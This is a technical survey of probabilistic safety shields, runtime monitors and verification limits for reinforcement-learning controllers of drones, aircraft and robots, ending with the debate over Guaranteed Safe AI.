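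The additive delta-shield exceeded the limit in two of the four tasks because it allowed every action, but on the large drone task it was both safer and more permissive than the shields built from runs. A heuristic shield can therefore work very well for a particular system, and if the controller is fixed, an engineer can check the shield and controller together with a model checker. While the controller is still changing, only a shield that is safe for every policy gives a guarantee.

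The two simpler shields did poorly. The pessimistic one allowed almost exactly the same actions as the classical one. With the risk limit set at 5%, the optimistic one lowered the risk of an agent moving at random on the grid only from 73.3% to 73.1%. Judging by the formula for incurred risk, this is probably because a random agent spreads its risk over a great many branches, each so improbable that its own total stays below the allowance.

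The shields built from runs also have a weakness because they match the whole history of a run. A random agent rarely repeats a history, and on the small drone task a million recorded steps gave it no more freedom than the classical shield did. A version that considers only the current state allowed that agent 81% of its actions instead of 72%, with a failure probability of 2.7%. In many other cases, including the large drone task, ignoring the history made the shield much stricter.

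Speed is not a serious obstacle for systems of this size. The slowest shield in the main tests made about 700 decisions a second, and none needed more than 500 MB of memory. But the online shield became slower as runs grew longer, and the runs in the main tests were only 50 steps long. The longest run in any test had 200 steps, or twenty seconds of driving at ten steps a second.

### Giving the controller a risk budget

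Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a strict guarantee without excluding any safe policy. They do so by requiring the controller to provide more than an action. The state includes a risk budget q, which is the highest probability of failure permitted from now on, and at the start q equals the overall limit. When the controller takes an action a in state s, it also assigns a budget q(s′) to every possible successor. The shield accepts the combination if

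- q(s′) ≥ V(s′) for every successor s′, and
- Σ T(s′ | s, a) × q(s′) ≤ q.

The first condition ensures that the controller can keep to the new budget. The second ensures that the average of the new budgets is no higher than the present one, so the controller can give one successor a larger budget only by giving others smaller ones. If the controller draws its action at random, the average also runs over the actions.

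The system then fails with probability at most q, for the same reason that a stochastic barrier function with β = 0 bounds the risk of a run of any length. The budget takes the place of the barrier function. It is never negative, it is 1 in every unsafe state because V is 1 there, and by the second condition it never rises on average. Unlike a barrier function, the budget takes values that the controller chooses during the run.

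For the robot with a limit of 0.2, taking the first shortcut uses 0.1 of the budget for the branch that fails. The other branch has probability 0.9, so its budget is at most 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. The second shortcut would need 0.19, so the shield blocks it. The robot may still choose its action at random and take the second shortcut with probability up to 12%, at which point the overall risk reaches 0.2. If it takes the first detour instead, it keeps the full budget of 0.2, and the shield allows the second shortcut.

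In the five-state MDP, the controller must divide its budget before the run reaches L or R. It can assign 1 to L and 0 to R, the reverse, or one half to each. The shield still permits every safe policy, because the controller can assign each successor the policy's probability of failing from there. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns shields that receive only the run and the proposed action. The budgets supply the missing information about the other branches. However, an existing controller that outputs only actions cannot use the shield until someone adds a method for choosing budgets.

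V is rarely known exactly, so the shield uses an upper bound on it. Ordinary value iteration gives a lower bound, which might let the controller assign a budget that no policy can stay within. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration. They prove that if some policy has a risk strictly below the limit, the best shielded policy approaches the best safe policy as the bound tightens.

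The experiments compared controllers trained inside the shield with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, against unshielded PPO and two methods that penalise or constrain risk during training. The shielded controllers stayed within the risk limits, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%, throughout training. In four grid tasks they also reached the highest possible reward or close to it. The two methods that penalise or constrain risk both seemed to learn the safety constraint, but neither learned to earn a good reward in every task. The shield slowed learning most in a task where the shortest path to the goal ran through lava, because the controller first had to find a safer route.

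The largest test was a version of *Pac-Man* whose model had more than 100,000 states. The model left out the coins because they affected the reward but not whether a ghost caught the player. Omitting everything irrelevant to safety makes the model much smaller, but someone has to know which details are irrelevant.

Safety throughout training also means only that the risk of failure in each run stays within the limit. A controller that trains for 1,000 runs with a limit of 1% may therefore fail about ten times, which matters far more in a real vehicle than in a simulator.

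### Shields for uncertain probabilities

A shield computed from wrong probabilities may enforce the wrong limit. If an action fails with probability 0.1 and an engineer samples it ten times, the engineer has a 35% chance of seeing no failures. If the engineer then entered the observed frequency, 0, as the risk, the shield would not restrict the action. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the same data runs from 0 to 31%, which includes the true value.

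Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the shield from such intervals. Their model is a robust MDP, so the budget condition has to hold for the worst distribution t that the model allows:

maximum over t of Σ t(s′) × q(s′) ≤ q

For example, suppose the taxiing aircraft is at the edge with three steps left and a budget of 6%. The controller proposes gentle steering and assigns budgets of 1% to the centre and 5% to the edge; off the taxiway always gets 100%. With the exact probabilities from the original table, the average is 4.9%, so the shield accepts. If the engineer knows the probabilities only within the ranges used earlier, the worst-case probabilities are again 0.45 for the centre, 0.52 for the edge and 0.03 for off the taxiway. The average is then 6.05%, so the controller has to reduce one of the budgets slightly.

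The method obtains the intervals by sampling every action in every state and dividing the permitted error probability among all the transitions. With the chosen confidence, all the true probabilities then lie within their intervals, so every policy that the shield accepts meets the limit on the real system. As with other claims about unlimited runs, the engineer also has to know either which transitions are possible or a lower bound on their probabilities.

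Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two variants each of three tasks, with 95% confidence and between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the safety requirement in the tests. A shield built from the observed frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently missed the requirement when the number of samples was small or moderate. When data were scarce, the robust shields gave lower rewards, and in a slippery version of *Pac-Man* the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could satisfy the limit. With more samples, the results approached those of a shield with the exact model.

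Each measurement of safety used only 15 runs. Even 15 runs without a failure can rule out only failure rates above 18% at 95% confidence, so the experiments provide little evidence about small risk limits. The evidence for those comes from the proof, which assumes that the sampled transitions follow the same probabilities as the system in operation.

### Learning the model during training

Sampling every action in every state requires a simulator that can start in any state. A robot learning in the real world has to gather its data while it acts, before it has a reliable shield. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues study this case in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They assume that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. Their program counts the transitions during training and, by default, recomputes the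 intervals and the shield after every 1,000 runs.

The shield allows an action if some policy could then keep the system safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 95%, under the worst probabilities in the intervals. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. The shield does not track the risk already taken in a run, so, like the delta-shield, it does not limit the risk of the whole run. The default intervals adapt quickly to new data but carry no statistical guarantee.

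A cautious shield can prevent the exploration that would improve it. It blocks actions the controller has never tried as well as those that have often failed, because the worst-case risk of both is high. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the controller ignore the shield on a random 5% of steps. Without this exception, controllers in two of the five tasks failed to discover better routes. But in a 20-step task where one aircraft avoids another, the exception leaves an average of one step per run unprotected.

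The final policies in that aircraft task were unsafe in 8.3% of runs, even though the shield's threshold was 5%. The other aircraft moves at random, so its behavior takes a lot of data to learn, and the shield mostly had to fall back on the least dangerous actions. The controller also tended to stay on the first tolerable route it found. The program had the most data about that route, so the route's intervals were narrow and it looked safer than routes the controller had hardly tried. Recomputing the shield every 250 runs raised the unsafe rate to 12.9%, while waiting 2,000 runs lowered it to 7.0%. In a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, recomputing more often was safer, with unsafe rates of 0.0% at 250 runs and 8.2% at 2,000.

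How many steps the shield looks ahead can matter even more. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it may slip into an unsafe state. It then follows that road for 100 steps.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: unsafe runs | Crossroads: reward | Gravity well: unsafe runs | Gravity well: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
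| 50 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At the crossroads, the agent still took the dangerous road with a lookahead of 75 steps, and only a lookahead that covered the whole road prevented this. Near the gravity well, each increase in lookahead made the agent safer but less successful. A designer who doesn't know how long a dangerous choice takes to cause harm cannot use the 5% threshold to choose the right lookahead.

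## Monitors that test the guarantee during operation

A shield built from sampled probabilities assumes that the system in operation still follows them, and every proof described so far relies on a similar assumption. Brakes wear, sensors drift and the weather changes, so an assumption that was true at design time may later be false. A runtime monitor observes the running system and raises an alarm when a condition appears to fail. It usually needs little computation because it examines only the run that happens. It can also treat the component as a black box.

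Monitors differ in what they test. For a car that must stay in its lane, the simplest monitor raises an alarm once the car has left the lane. It gives no false alarms if its readings are correct, but it also provides no advance warning. A predictive monitor estimates the probability that the car will leave the lane in the next few seconds. A certificate monitor compares the car's movements with the one-step condition the safety proof relies on, so it can detect a wrong assumption while the car is still in the middle of the lane.

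### Betting against a certificate

A single step of a random system can't settle whether an expected-value condition holds, so a certificate monitor has to add up evidence over many steps. Giacobbe and colleagues do this with a program that bets imaginary money against the certificate. The program starts with a wealth of 1. At each step it

1. chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, using only what it has observed so far,
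2. observes the next state and computes a score W, and
3. multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW.

To compute the score, the monitor subtracts the average change that the condition allows from the actual change in the certificate function, then divides the result by a number large enough to keep the score from falling below −1. The wealth therefore never becomes negative. If the condition holds, the expected score is zero or negative, so no choice of stakes can make the wealth grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The monitor raises its alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 5%.

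This limit holds for a run of any length, so the monitor can check its wealth after every step without pushing the probability of a false alarm above δ. It also holds for a system that starts violating the guarantee partway through a run, since the probability of an alarm before the first violation is still at most δ.

The earlier robot, which moves 0.01 forwards or backwards at each step, shows how the bets work. Its certificate requires the distance to the target to fall by at least 0.005 per step on average. A forward step exceeds this requirement by 0.005, and a slip backwards falls short of it by 0.015. Dividing by 0.02 gives scores of −0.25 and 0.75. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, the expected score is 0.75 × (−0.25) + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0, so the bet is fair.

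At the steepest point of the route, the slip probability in the experiments ranged from 0.3125, which reduces the robot's progress by a quarter, to 0.5, at which the robot makes no progress on average. With a stake of 0.2, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.15 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.95. The table gives the change in wealth per step over a typical long run at a constant slip probability.

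| Slip probability | Stake 0.2 | Stake 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (condition holds) | −0.4% | −7.3% |
| 0.3125 | +0.8% | −2.3% |
| 0.5 | +4.5% | +15% |

At a slip probability of 0.5, the wealth reaches 20 after about 68 steps with the small stake and about 22 with the large one. At 0.3125, the large stake reduces the wealth even though the condition is false, because the many small losses outweigh the occasional gains. A good monitor therefore has to use a larger stake for a stronger violation, even though the strength of the violation is not known in advance.

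The monitor therefore picks the stake that would have done best on past scores. Giacobbe and colleagues compared three ways of weighting those scores. The uniform monitor weights them equally, the temporal monitor gives more weight to recent ones, and the spatial monitor gives more weight to those from states close to the current one. A poorly chosen stake delays detection but does not affect the limit on false alarms.

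A monitor could also lose most of its money before a violation begins. To prevent this, it keeps some in reserve to open new betting accounts at regular intervals. In tests on control systems, the monitor opened an account every 256 observations, with 1/2 of the initial money in the first, 1/6 in the second, 1/12 in the third and so on. An account opened after 25,600 observations receives only about 1/10,300 of the initial money. To trigger the alarm on its own, it has to grow about 206,000-fold, compared with 40-fold for the first account, so the monitor detects new faults more slowly as a run goes on.

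### What the monitors detected and missed

Giacobbe and colleagues tested the monitors by introducing faults into simulated systems while leaving the certificates unchanged. The table covers a heated building, a pair of water tanks and a linear controller, with 50 runs per setting and at most 32,768 observations per run. For each monitor it gives the number of runs with an alarm, and the median delay, measured in observations, if at least half the runs had one.

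| Fault | Steps that violate the condition | Uniform | Temporal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building: 8% heating loss | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building: 12% heating loss | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks: inflow bursts, probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks: inflow bursts, probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller: 5% feedback loss | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
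| Linear controller: 20% feedback loss | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building, the condition failed in some states but held by a comfortable margin in others, so the average score over a whole run was negative and betting on that average would lose. The spatial monitor could bet mainly in the states where earlier bets had won, so it detected the fault in every run, while the other two monitors never did.

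With a 5% feedback loss, the linear controller violated its condition at every step, but each of the three monitors raised an alarm in fewer than half the runs. The expected score was about 0.01, too small to distinguish reliably from noise in a run of that length. With a 20% loss, the expected score was about 0.04, and all three monitors raised an alarm in every run.

False alarms are limited in every case, but missed violations are limited only if the violation is strong and lasting. Suppose that the expected score is at least ε at each of N successive steps, that no score exceeds 1, and that an account with wealth ρ always stakes ε/2. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that the monitor then raises an alarm by the end of those steps with probability at least 1 − γ if

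N ≥ (8/ε²) × ln(1/(δργ))

With δ and γ at 5% and ρ at 1/2, this takes about 860 steps for ε = 0.25, 21,400 for ε = 0.05 and 535,000 for ε = 0.01. At ten steps a second, 535,000 steps take about 15 hours. Reducing false alarms increases N much less than reducing ε does. Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million makes N only 2.6 times as large.

Such a monitor may therefore miss a short violation, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the certificate still holds. In one simulated run, the expected score rose to 0.05 for 256 observations, and none of six versions of the monitor reached the alarm level.

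The spatial monitor also raised alarms more often on 16 pairs of neural controllers and certificates, in 43% of runs compared with about 11% for each of the other monitors. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers had slowed the systems down to obtain longer runs and had not verified that the certificates held for the slower versions even without a fault.

All these monitors need accurate readings of the whole state. In one test, the building's controller underestimated the temperature by up to 3 degrees while the monitor received the true temperature. A monitor that shared the controller's faulty thermometer would have computed its scores from wrong temperatures.

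### Predicting a violation from partial observations

A sensor often shows only roughly where the system is. *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* (Feng, An and Xu, 2025) uses such observations to update a safety guarantee during a run. For example, if the taxiing aircraft starts at the centre and steers gently for two steps, its initial probability of staying on the taxiway is 99.8%. If a sensor shows it at the edge after one step, that probability falls to 98%. The aircraft had a 0.1 probability of being observed at the edge and a 0.002 probability of being observed there and then leaving the taxiway, so its probability of leaving is now 0.002/0.1, or 2%. If the sensor instead shows it at the centre, it cannot leave the taxiway in the remaining step.

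For continuous systems, these two probabilities are hard to compute exactly. Feng and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound p on the probability that the observations and a failure both occur, and a lower bound q on the probability of the observations alone. The probability of staying safe, given the observations, is then at least 1 − p/q.

Most of the computation happens before the run, when an optimisation program finds a stochastic barrier function that bounds the risk from each state. After each observation, the monitor recomputes p and q by recursing backward from that observation to the start, assigning zero to every state that an observation rules out. If there is only one possible start state and the recursion is exact, p/q is the probability-weighted average of the barrier function over the states the system may now be in.

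In tests on nine systems, five observations raised the guaranteed probability of success from 0.504 to 0.963 in one case and lowered it from 0.704 to 0.124 in another. The 0.124 is only a lower bound, so it does not show that failure is likely. Updates took between 0.01 and 5.62 seconds and generally became slower as observations accumulated, so some would come too late for a vehicle that makes ten decisions a second. The method also assumes that the noise distribution is known and, unlike a betting monitor, does not test that assumption.

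### Predicting by simulation

*SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) instead uses sampling to estimate the probability that a requirement is met. It checks requirements written in probabilistic signal temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the probability of no collision in the next ten seconds is at least 0.99". Engineers supply pairs of true values and sensor readings, and the tool fits a noise model to the differences. In operation, it uses this model to generate many possible signals from each new reading. It then computes the margin by which each signal meets or misses the requirement, and calculates the share that meet it.

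The tool was tested on a 15-minute drive in a city simulator. At a crowded intersection, the car's lateral error was still within the permitted 0.3 metres, but uncertainty about where pedestrians would go had lowered the estimated probability of avoiding a collision for ten seconds to 0.94, below the required 0.99. The system slowed the car and left more room to the side, and the estimate returned to 0.99 within 1.8 seconds. A monitor that checked only lateral error would not have raised an alarm. This was a single event in a simulator, and it does not show whether the car would have hit anyone without these changes.

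The tool is fast enough for real control systems. It took a median of 0.64 milliseconds per reading in the simulator, where sensors supplied 500 readings a second. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, inexpensive computer, it checked 60 requirements on a real vehicle 85 times a second for two hours without missing a deadline.

Its statistical guarantee covers sampling error but not errors in the fitted noise model, which more samples cannot correct. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 sampled signals put an estimate within 0.05 of the true probability under that model with 95% confidence. This confidence applies to each estimate separately. One estimate per reading makes 450,000 in a 15-minute drive, and at 95% confidence up to 22,500 of them, on average, could miss by more than 0.05.

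### Requirements that no finite run can settle

No finite run can prove or refute that a patrolling drone will keep returning to its charger forever. Engineers often write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL). Conventional LTL monitors answer "true", "false" or "inconclusive". In *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, Fischer (2025) notes that these monitors always answer "inconclusive" for 43 of 97 formulas from a collection of common specifications.

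Fischer's own monitor gives a yes-or-no verdict with a measure of confidence. It assumes that the system is an unknown Markov chain with finitely many states, each state can be observed exactly, and every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min. The monitor builds the chain that makes the run so far most likely, which contains only the states and transitions already observed. Every run of that chain ends up moving among the same set of states forever, so the requirement holds with probability 0 or 1, which determines the verdict.

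The verdict may be wrong if the real system can leave this set by a transition that it has not yet taken. Let m be the smallest number of times that the run has moved on from any state in the set. The confidence score is

(1/(1 − p_min))ᵐ

A score of 100 means the observed run is at least 100 times more probable under the monitor's chain than under any chain in which the verdict might be wrong. With p_min = 0.01, the drone would have to leave every state on its circuit 459 times to reach that score. If the probability of a crash could be as low as one in a billion per visit, the drone would need 4.6 billion visits to each state.

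Fischer proves that, with probability 1, the verdict eventually becomes correct and the score grows without limit. The proof gives no bound on how long this takes, and a score of 100 does not mean the verdict has a 99% probability of being correct. In a small experiment on artificial chains, Fischer estimated the share of runs that meet a requirement by stopping each run at a score of 100. Compared with stopping after a fixed number of steps, this was more accurate when successful runs ended in a small set of states, but less efficient when the set was large.

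### Proving the monitor's code

These guarantees describe algorithms, but the program that runs on the vehicle may contain mistakes. NASA writes some of its monitors in Copilot, a language whose compiler turns a short specification into C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, which takes each generated program and proves that it raises the same alarms as its specification on every input.

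The proof is another induction over single steps. The tool shows that the specification and the C program start in matching states. It then shows that, from any pair of matching states, one step triggers the same alarms in both and leads to another matching pair. This matching relation between states is a bisimulation.

One example is a thermostat that signals when the average of the last five temperatures falls below 18 °C or rises above 21 °C. The C program stores these temperatures in an array. The tool proves five facts about the initial values and 44 about each step. Of the 44, ten show that the stored values match the specification, and 30 show that the program never reads or writes outside the array. The other four show that the signals occur at the same times with the same values.

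The project took just under a year and uncovered several bugs in Copilot. In one, the generated code computed the sign of 0 as 1 instead of 0. Verified monitors have since flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, where they warn of dangerous mode changes such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

The proof relies on the Clang compiler and on the tool's models of Copilot and of the compiled code. By default, it treats floating-point operations as black boxes, so it shows that the program performs the same operations in the same order as the specification, but not that rounding errors are harmless. This gap would matter for a betting monitor, which updates its wealth by multiplication thousands of times. The tool also does not check whether the specification expresses what the engineers intended, which Scott and colleagues treat as separate from the correctness of the code.

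### When the alarm comes too late

The delay of a certificate monitor adds to the risk. If a barrier function rises on average by up to e more per step than its certificate allows, the bound on the failure probability grows by e at every step until the alarm. With e = 0.0001 and the building's delay of 732 observations, that adds about 7 percentage points. At ten observations a second, a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second would travel almost 1.5 kilometres during the same delay. Such a monitor cannot replace a gate that checks every command, but it is better suited to gradual changes, such as wear, that reduce a safety margin long before they cause an accident.

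An alarm also doesn't mean harm is close. The robot that slips with probability 0.3125 at the steepest point still reaches its target, but later than the certificate requires. Stopping a robot in response does little harm, but an aircraft in flight needs a fallback controller, and the proof for that controller may depend on the assumption that just failed. Giacobbe and colleagues leave the design of shields and repairs that respond to their alarms to future work.

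Even an alarm that follows an accident can protect other systems of the same design. Airbus's announcement about the A320 followed an event on one aircraft and applied to about 6,000. A spatial monitor would also help engineers find the cause, because it stores recent scores with the states in which they arose, which indicates where the model is wrong. But a fleet needs a much stricter limit on false alarms than a single aircraft does. With δ = 5% for each aircraft, 6,000 monitors could raise an average of up to 300 false alarms even if every certificate still held.

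## What a proof is worth when the probabilities are wrong

A failure probability computed from a model is right only if the model's probabilities are right. A monitor may expose an error in them, but only after engineers have decided to run the system. Some of the guarantees described so far still hold in full when the distribution is wrong, while others become worthless.

### More noise than expected

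Suppose the noise in the halving system, x′ = 0.5x + w, has a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of the assumed 0.1. From the edge of the safe set, the noise then has to exceed 3.3 standard deviations instead of 5 to cause a failure. The worst one-step exit probability rises from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, about 1,500-fold. The table shows what can be proved with each method about the risk in one hour when the system starts at 0.

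| Method | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst one-step exit probability | 1% | none |
| Barrier function exp(a(x² − 1)), best a | 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2% |
| Set erosion | 3.7 × 10⁻¹² | 0.42% |
| Exact distribution of the state | 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.028% |

If the noise has 1.5 times the assumed standard deviation, the bound from the exact distribution grows 1.6 billion-fold. The chance that Gaussian noise exceeds k standard deviations falls roughly as exp(−k²/2), and the larger standard deviation divides k by 1.5. This raises the probability by a larger factor when k is large, so the computed probabilities of rarer failures depend more on the assumed noise.

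The right-hand column assumes that the engineer knows about the extra noise and redoes the proof. The old certificates give no bound under that noise. With a = 35, the best value for the smaller noise, and noise of 0.15, the barrier function's expected value after one step is infinite at every state, so its condition never holds.

A wrong distribution does not invalidate the inductive invariant for bounded noise or a safety gate's proof about the component it guards. Those proofs depend instead on limits, such as the largest possible disturbance or the weakest braking. Engineers who use them therefore have to justify a limit, which is often easier than justifying a distribution.

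### A bound for any error in the kernel

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. If the distance between the real kernel and the model's kernel is at most e at every state and action, the real risk over H steps differs from the model's by at most H × e.

The proof uses the backward recursion again. Let p be the real risk, p̂ the model's risk, E an average over real successors and Ê an average over the model's. Then

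pₙ(x) − p̂ₙ(x) = E[pₙ₋₁(x′) − p̂ₙ₋₁(x′)] + (E[p̂ₙ₋₁(x′)] − Ê[p̂ₙ₋₁(x′)])

If the claim holds for n − 1 steps, the first term is at most (n − 1)e in size. The second term is the difference between two averages of the same function, whose values lie between 0 and 1, so it is at most e in size. The total is at most ne.

The bound is reassuring for common failures but offers little reassurance for rare ones. The taxiing aircraft that always steers gently has a 27% risk over 100 steps, and if every row of its table is accurate to within 0.0001, the true risk is between 26% and 28%. For a rare failure, keeping the error below one in a billion over the 36,000 steps of an hour requires e to be less than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The two noise distributions above are 0.19 apart, so the bound exceeds 100% at the sixth step.

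A cleverer proof can't improve the bound much without further assumptions either. Suppose the noise has its assumed standard deviation of 0.1, except that once in a million steps on average something strikes the vehicle and w is 2. Every such strike carries the vehicle out of the safe set. The total variation distance from the assumed distribution is only about one in a million, and the overall standard deviation is 0.10002, too close to 0.1 for an engineer to notice the difference. But the hourly risk rises from 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ to 3.5%.

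A limit on relative error suits rare failures better. If each transition's true probability is at most 1.1 times its modelled value, the true risk over 30 steps is at most 1.1³⁰ (about 17) times the computed risk. A tiny risk then stays small, at least over short runs. However, this assumption rules out every transition that has probability zero in the model, including the strike.

### Errors that persist from one image to the next

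Learned perception is the hard case because nobody can derive its error rates from physics. A kernel built from error counts, like TaxiNet's, assumes that the rates will hold in operation and that errors are independent across images given the aircraft's state. Păsăreanu and colleagues state both conditions for their analysis: the input distribution stays fixed, and the test images are independent samples from it.

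The network put 62.39% of the images in the right class for distance from the centre line and 69.99% in the right class for heading. The aircraft had to stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. According to the published probabilities, when the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight, the controller wrongly turns right with probability 0.266. The aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right, where the controller turns right again with probability 0.037 and breaks the heading limit. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 1.0% chance of failure within two steps, and the corresponding route to the left adds almost nothing.

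The multiplication is valid only if the two errors are independent. If the same glare or shadow causes both, the probability could be as high as 3.7%, even with the same error rates in each state.

Longer sequences make the difference much larger. Suppose a network misreads 10% of images and an accident takes five misreadings in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of misreading five given consecutive images is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If a misreading is followed by another 90% of the time, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 6.6%. A test on shuffled images can't distinguish the two cases, since the network is wrong 10% of the time in both.

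Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard, a check on the network's internal values that 82.1% of the images passed. Accuracy on those images rose to 65.78% for distance and 76% for heading, and the computed failure probabilities fell. When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops the aircraft after a set number of failures. The model treats the images as independent, so the probability that three in a row fail the check is 0.179³, or 0.6%. But images taken a moment apart are often nearly identical, and if all three always passed or failed together, that probability would be about 18%.

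Misreadings that never occurred in the data are another weak point. None of the 2,101 images with the aircraft pointing left was read as pointing right, so the model assigns that error a probability of 0. The data rule out only rates above about 0.14%. At that rate, an aircraft left of the line and pointing left would break the heading limit in the next step with probability 0.09%, about twenty times the model's figure. The researchers computed confidence intervals for the final result but left out unobserved transitions, and the calculation timed out after two hours for horizons beyond four steps. With fixed probabilities, the calculation took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps.

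Later studies relaxed the first assumption more than the second. Watson and colleagues built separate kernels for bright and dark images and bounded the risk over any sequence of these conditions, which accounts for errors that persist because the lighting stays the same. They still assumed that the distribution of estimates depends only on the lighting condition and the discrete state, and they left gradual shifts to future work.

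Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, ask whether a model built in one environment still fits another. They build an interval Markov model from images taken in the first environment and prove a safety bound for it. They then collect data in the new environment and use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals.

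For example, suppose the model allows a rate of correct estimates between 85% and 95%, and every rate is equally plausible before the new data arrive. If nine of ten new estimates are correct, the probability that the true rate lies in that range is 41%. If 90 of 100 are correct, the probability is about 89%. If 54 of 100 are correct, which is close to TaxiNet's record on dark images, it is practically zero. A low probability can therefore mean either that the environment has changed or that there are too few images to tell.

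The method reliably separated familiar environments from changed ones in a synthetic task and in a simulated car that has to climb a hill. Its way of combining the states is harder to defend. Peper and colleagues recommend taking the median over all states, because states with few images would otherwise lower the result. But the median can be 95% even if almost half the states don't match at all, and those might be the dangerous ones. Their safety theorem requires the whole new system to fit the model. If each of 100 independent states fits with probability 99%, the chance that all of them fit is 37%. They also assume that the environment's random effect is drawn anew at every step, so the guarantee doesn't cover persistent errors.

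### Learning the probabilities from operation

Engineers can keep measuring probabilities that may be out of date. Calinescu and colleagues' verification framework, ULTIMATE, estimates model parameters from expert knowledge, logs and data from the running system, then recomputes the results that depend on them. Their main example is a robot that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. Four linked models cover picking up the coat, judging whether the person is content, choosing which of two classifiers makes that judgement, and dressing the person. The robot's chance of picking up the coat depends on the lighting and the peg's position, so the engineers have to estimate it from trials.

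A calculation with invented numbers shows how the first model's result depends on the probability that an attempt succeeds. The robot has 90 seconds to pick up the coat, tries every 20 seconds on average, and tries again after 90% of failed attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, the robot fails to pick up the coat in time with probability 4.9%. If dimmer light lowers the success probability to 0.6, the failure probability rises to 11.5%. The model of the whole dressing session uses this failure probability as an input.

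Such updating works well for errors this frequent, but old data can hide a recent change. If a sensor failed 100 times in its first 10,000 readings and then 10 times in the next 100, the pooled estimate is 1.09%, although the current rate is probably near 10%. Giving recent data more weight makes the estimate adjust faster but also makes it noisier. For a failure that has never happened, the estimate depends mostly on what the engineer assumed beforehand.

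Gaussian processes apply the same idea to systems whose equations of motion are unknown. A Gaussian process uses a set of measurements to predict a function's value at every point, and gives a standard deviation for each prediction that is small near the measurements and large far from them. In 2020 Jackson, Laurenti, Frew and Lahijanian used such predictions, with bounds on their error, to build an interval Markov model of a system with unknown dynamics. A model checker could then compute safety bounds that account for the gaps in the data.

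The standard deviation depends on an assumption about how quickly the function varies. After one exact measurement, a common type of Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 has a standard deviation 0.1 away from the measurement that is 10% of its value without data. If the right length scale is 0.5, the figure should be 20%, so every interval near the measurement is half as wide as it should be. More measurements can correct the length scale where they are dense, but they don't detect a sudden change between two of them, such as a patch of ice.

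### Can any model of the physical world carry a guarantee?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of reasoning to advanced AI. Its design has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the outputs against both.

Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. For example, engineers formally verified that the Perseverance rover's landing software would not fail because of internal bugs, but their proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from 50% to about 40%. Dickson expects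 guarantees to cover at best "rough approximations" of a physical system's behavior over short periods. He adds that even a valid proof about a machine does not establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, down to its wiring.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model has to be sound, not exact. A model that only specifies that a temperature is below 50 degrees can support a proof that nothing overheats, as long as the temperature does stay below 50. Similarly, a proof that uses interval probabilities holds as long as the true probabilities lie within the intervals. She also points out that a proven bound of 1% on a risk is neither certainty nor just an estimate, and that a runtime monitor can switch to a backup controller when the data depart from the model.

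A proof is conditional and a monitor tests its condition, so an engineer can consistently want both. This makes for a weak objection from a critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, who likes the monitor but calls it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The critic also finds it laughable that anyone could build a sound model that is both loose enough to be true and tight enough to be useful.

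The point about soundness is much stronger. In the halving system, a model that allows any Gaussian noise up to 0.15 is sound for all the milder cases and gives a useful bound of 0.028% an hour. To be sound for the rare strike as well, the model has to allow it, and the bound is then at least 3.5%. An engineer who leaves the strike out needs evidence about the road to justify doing so, and no proof about the model can provide that evidence. Mechanical stops can justify a limit on an actuator, but nobody has a comparable limit on what might appear in front of a camera.

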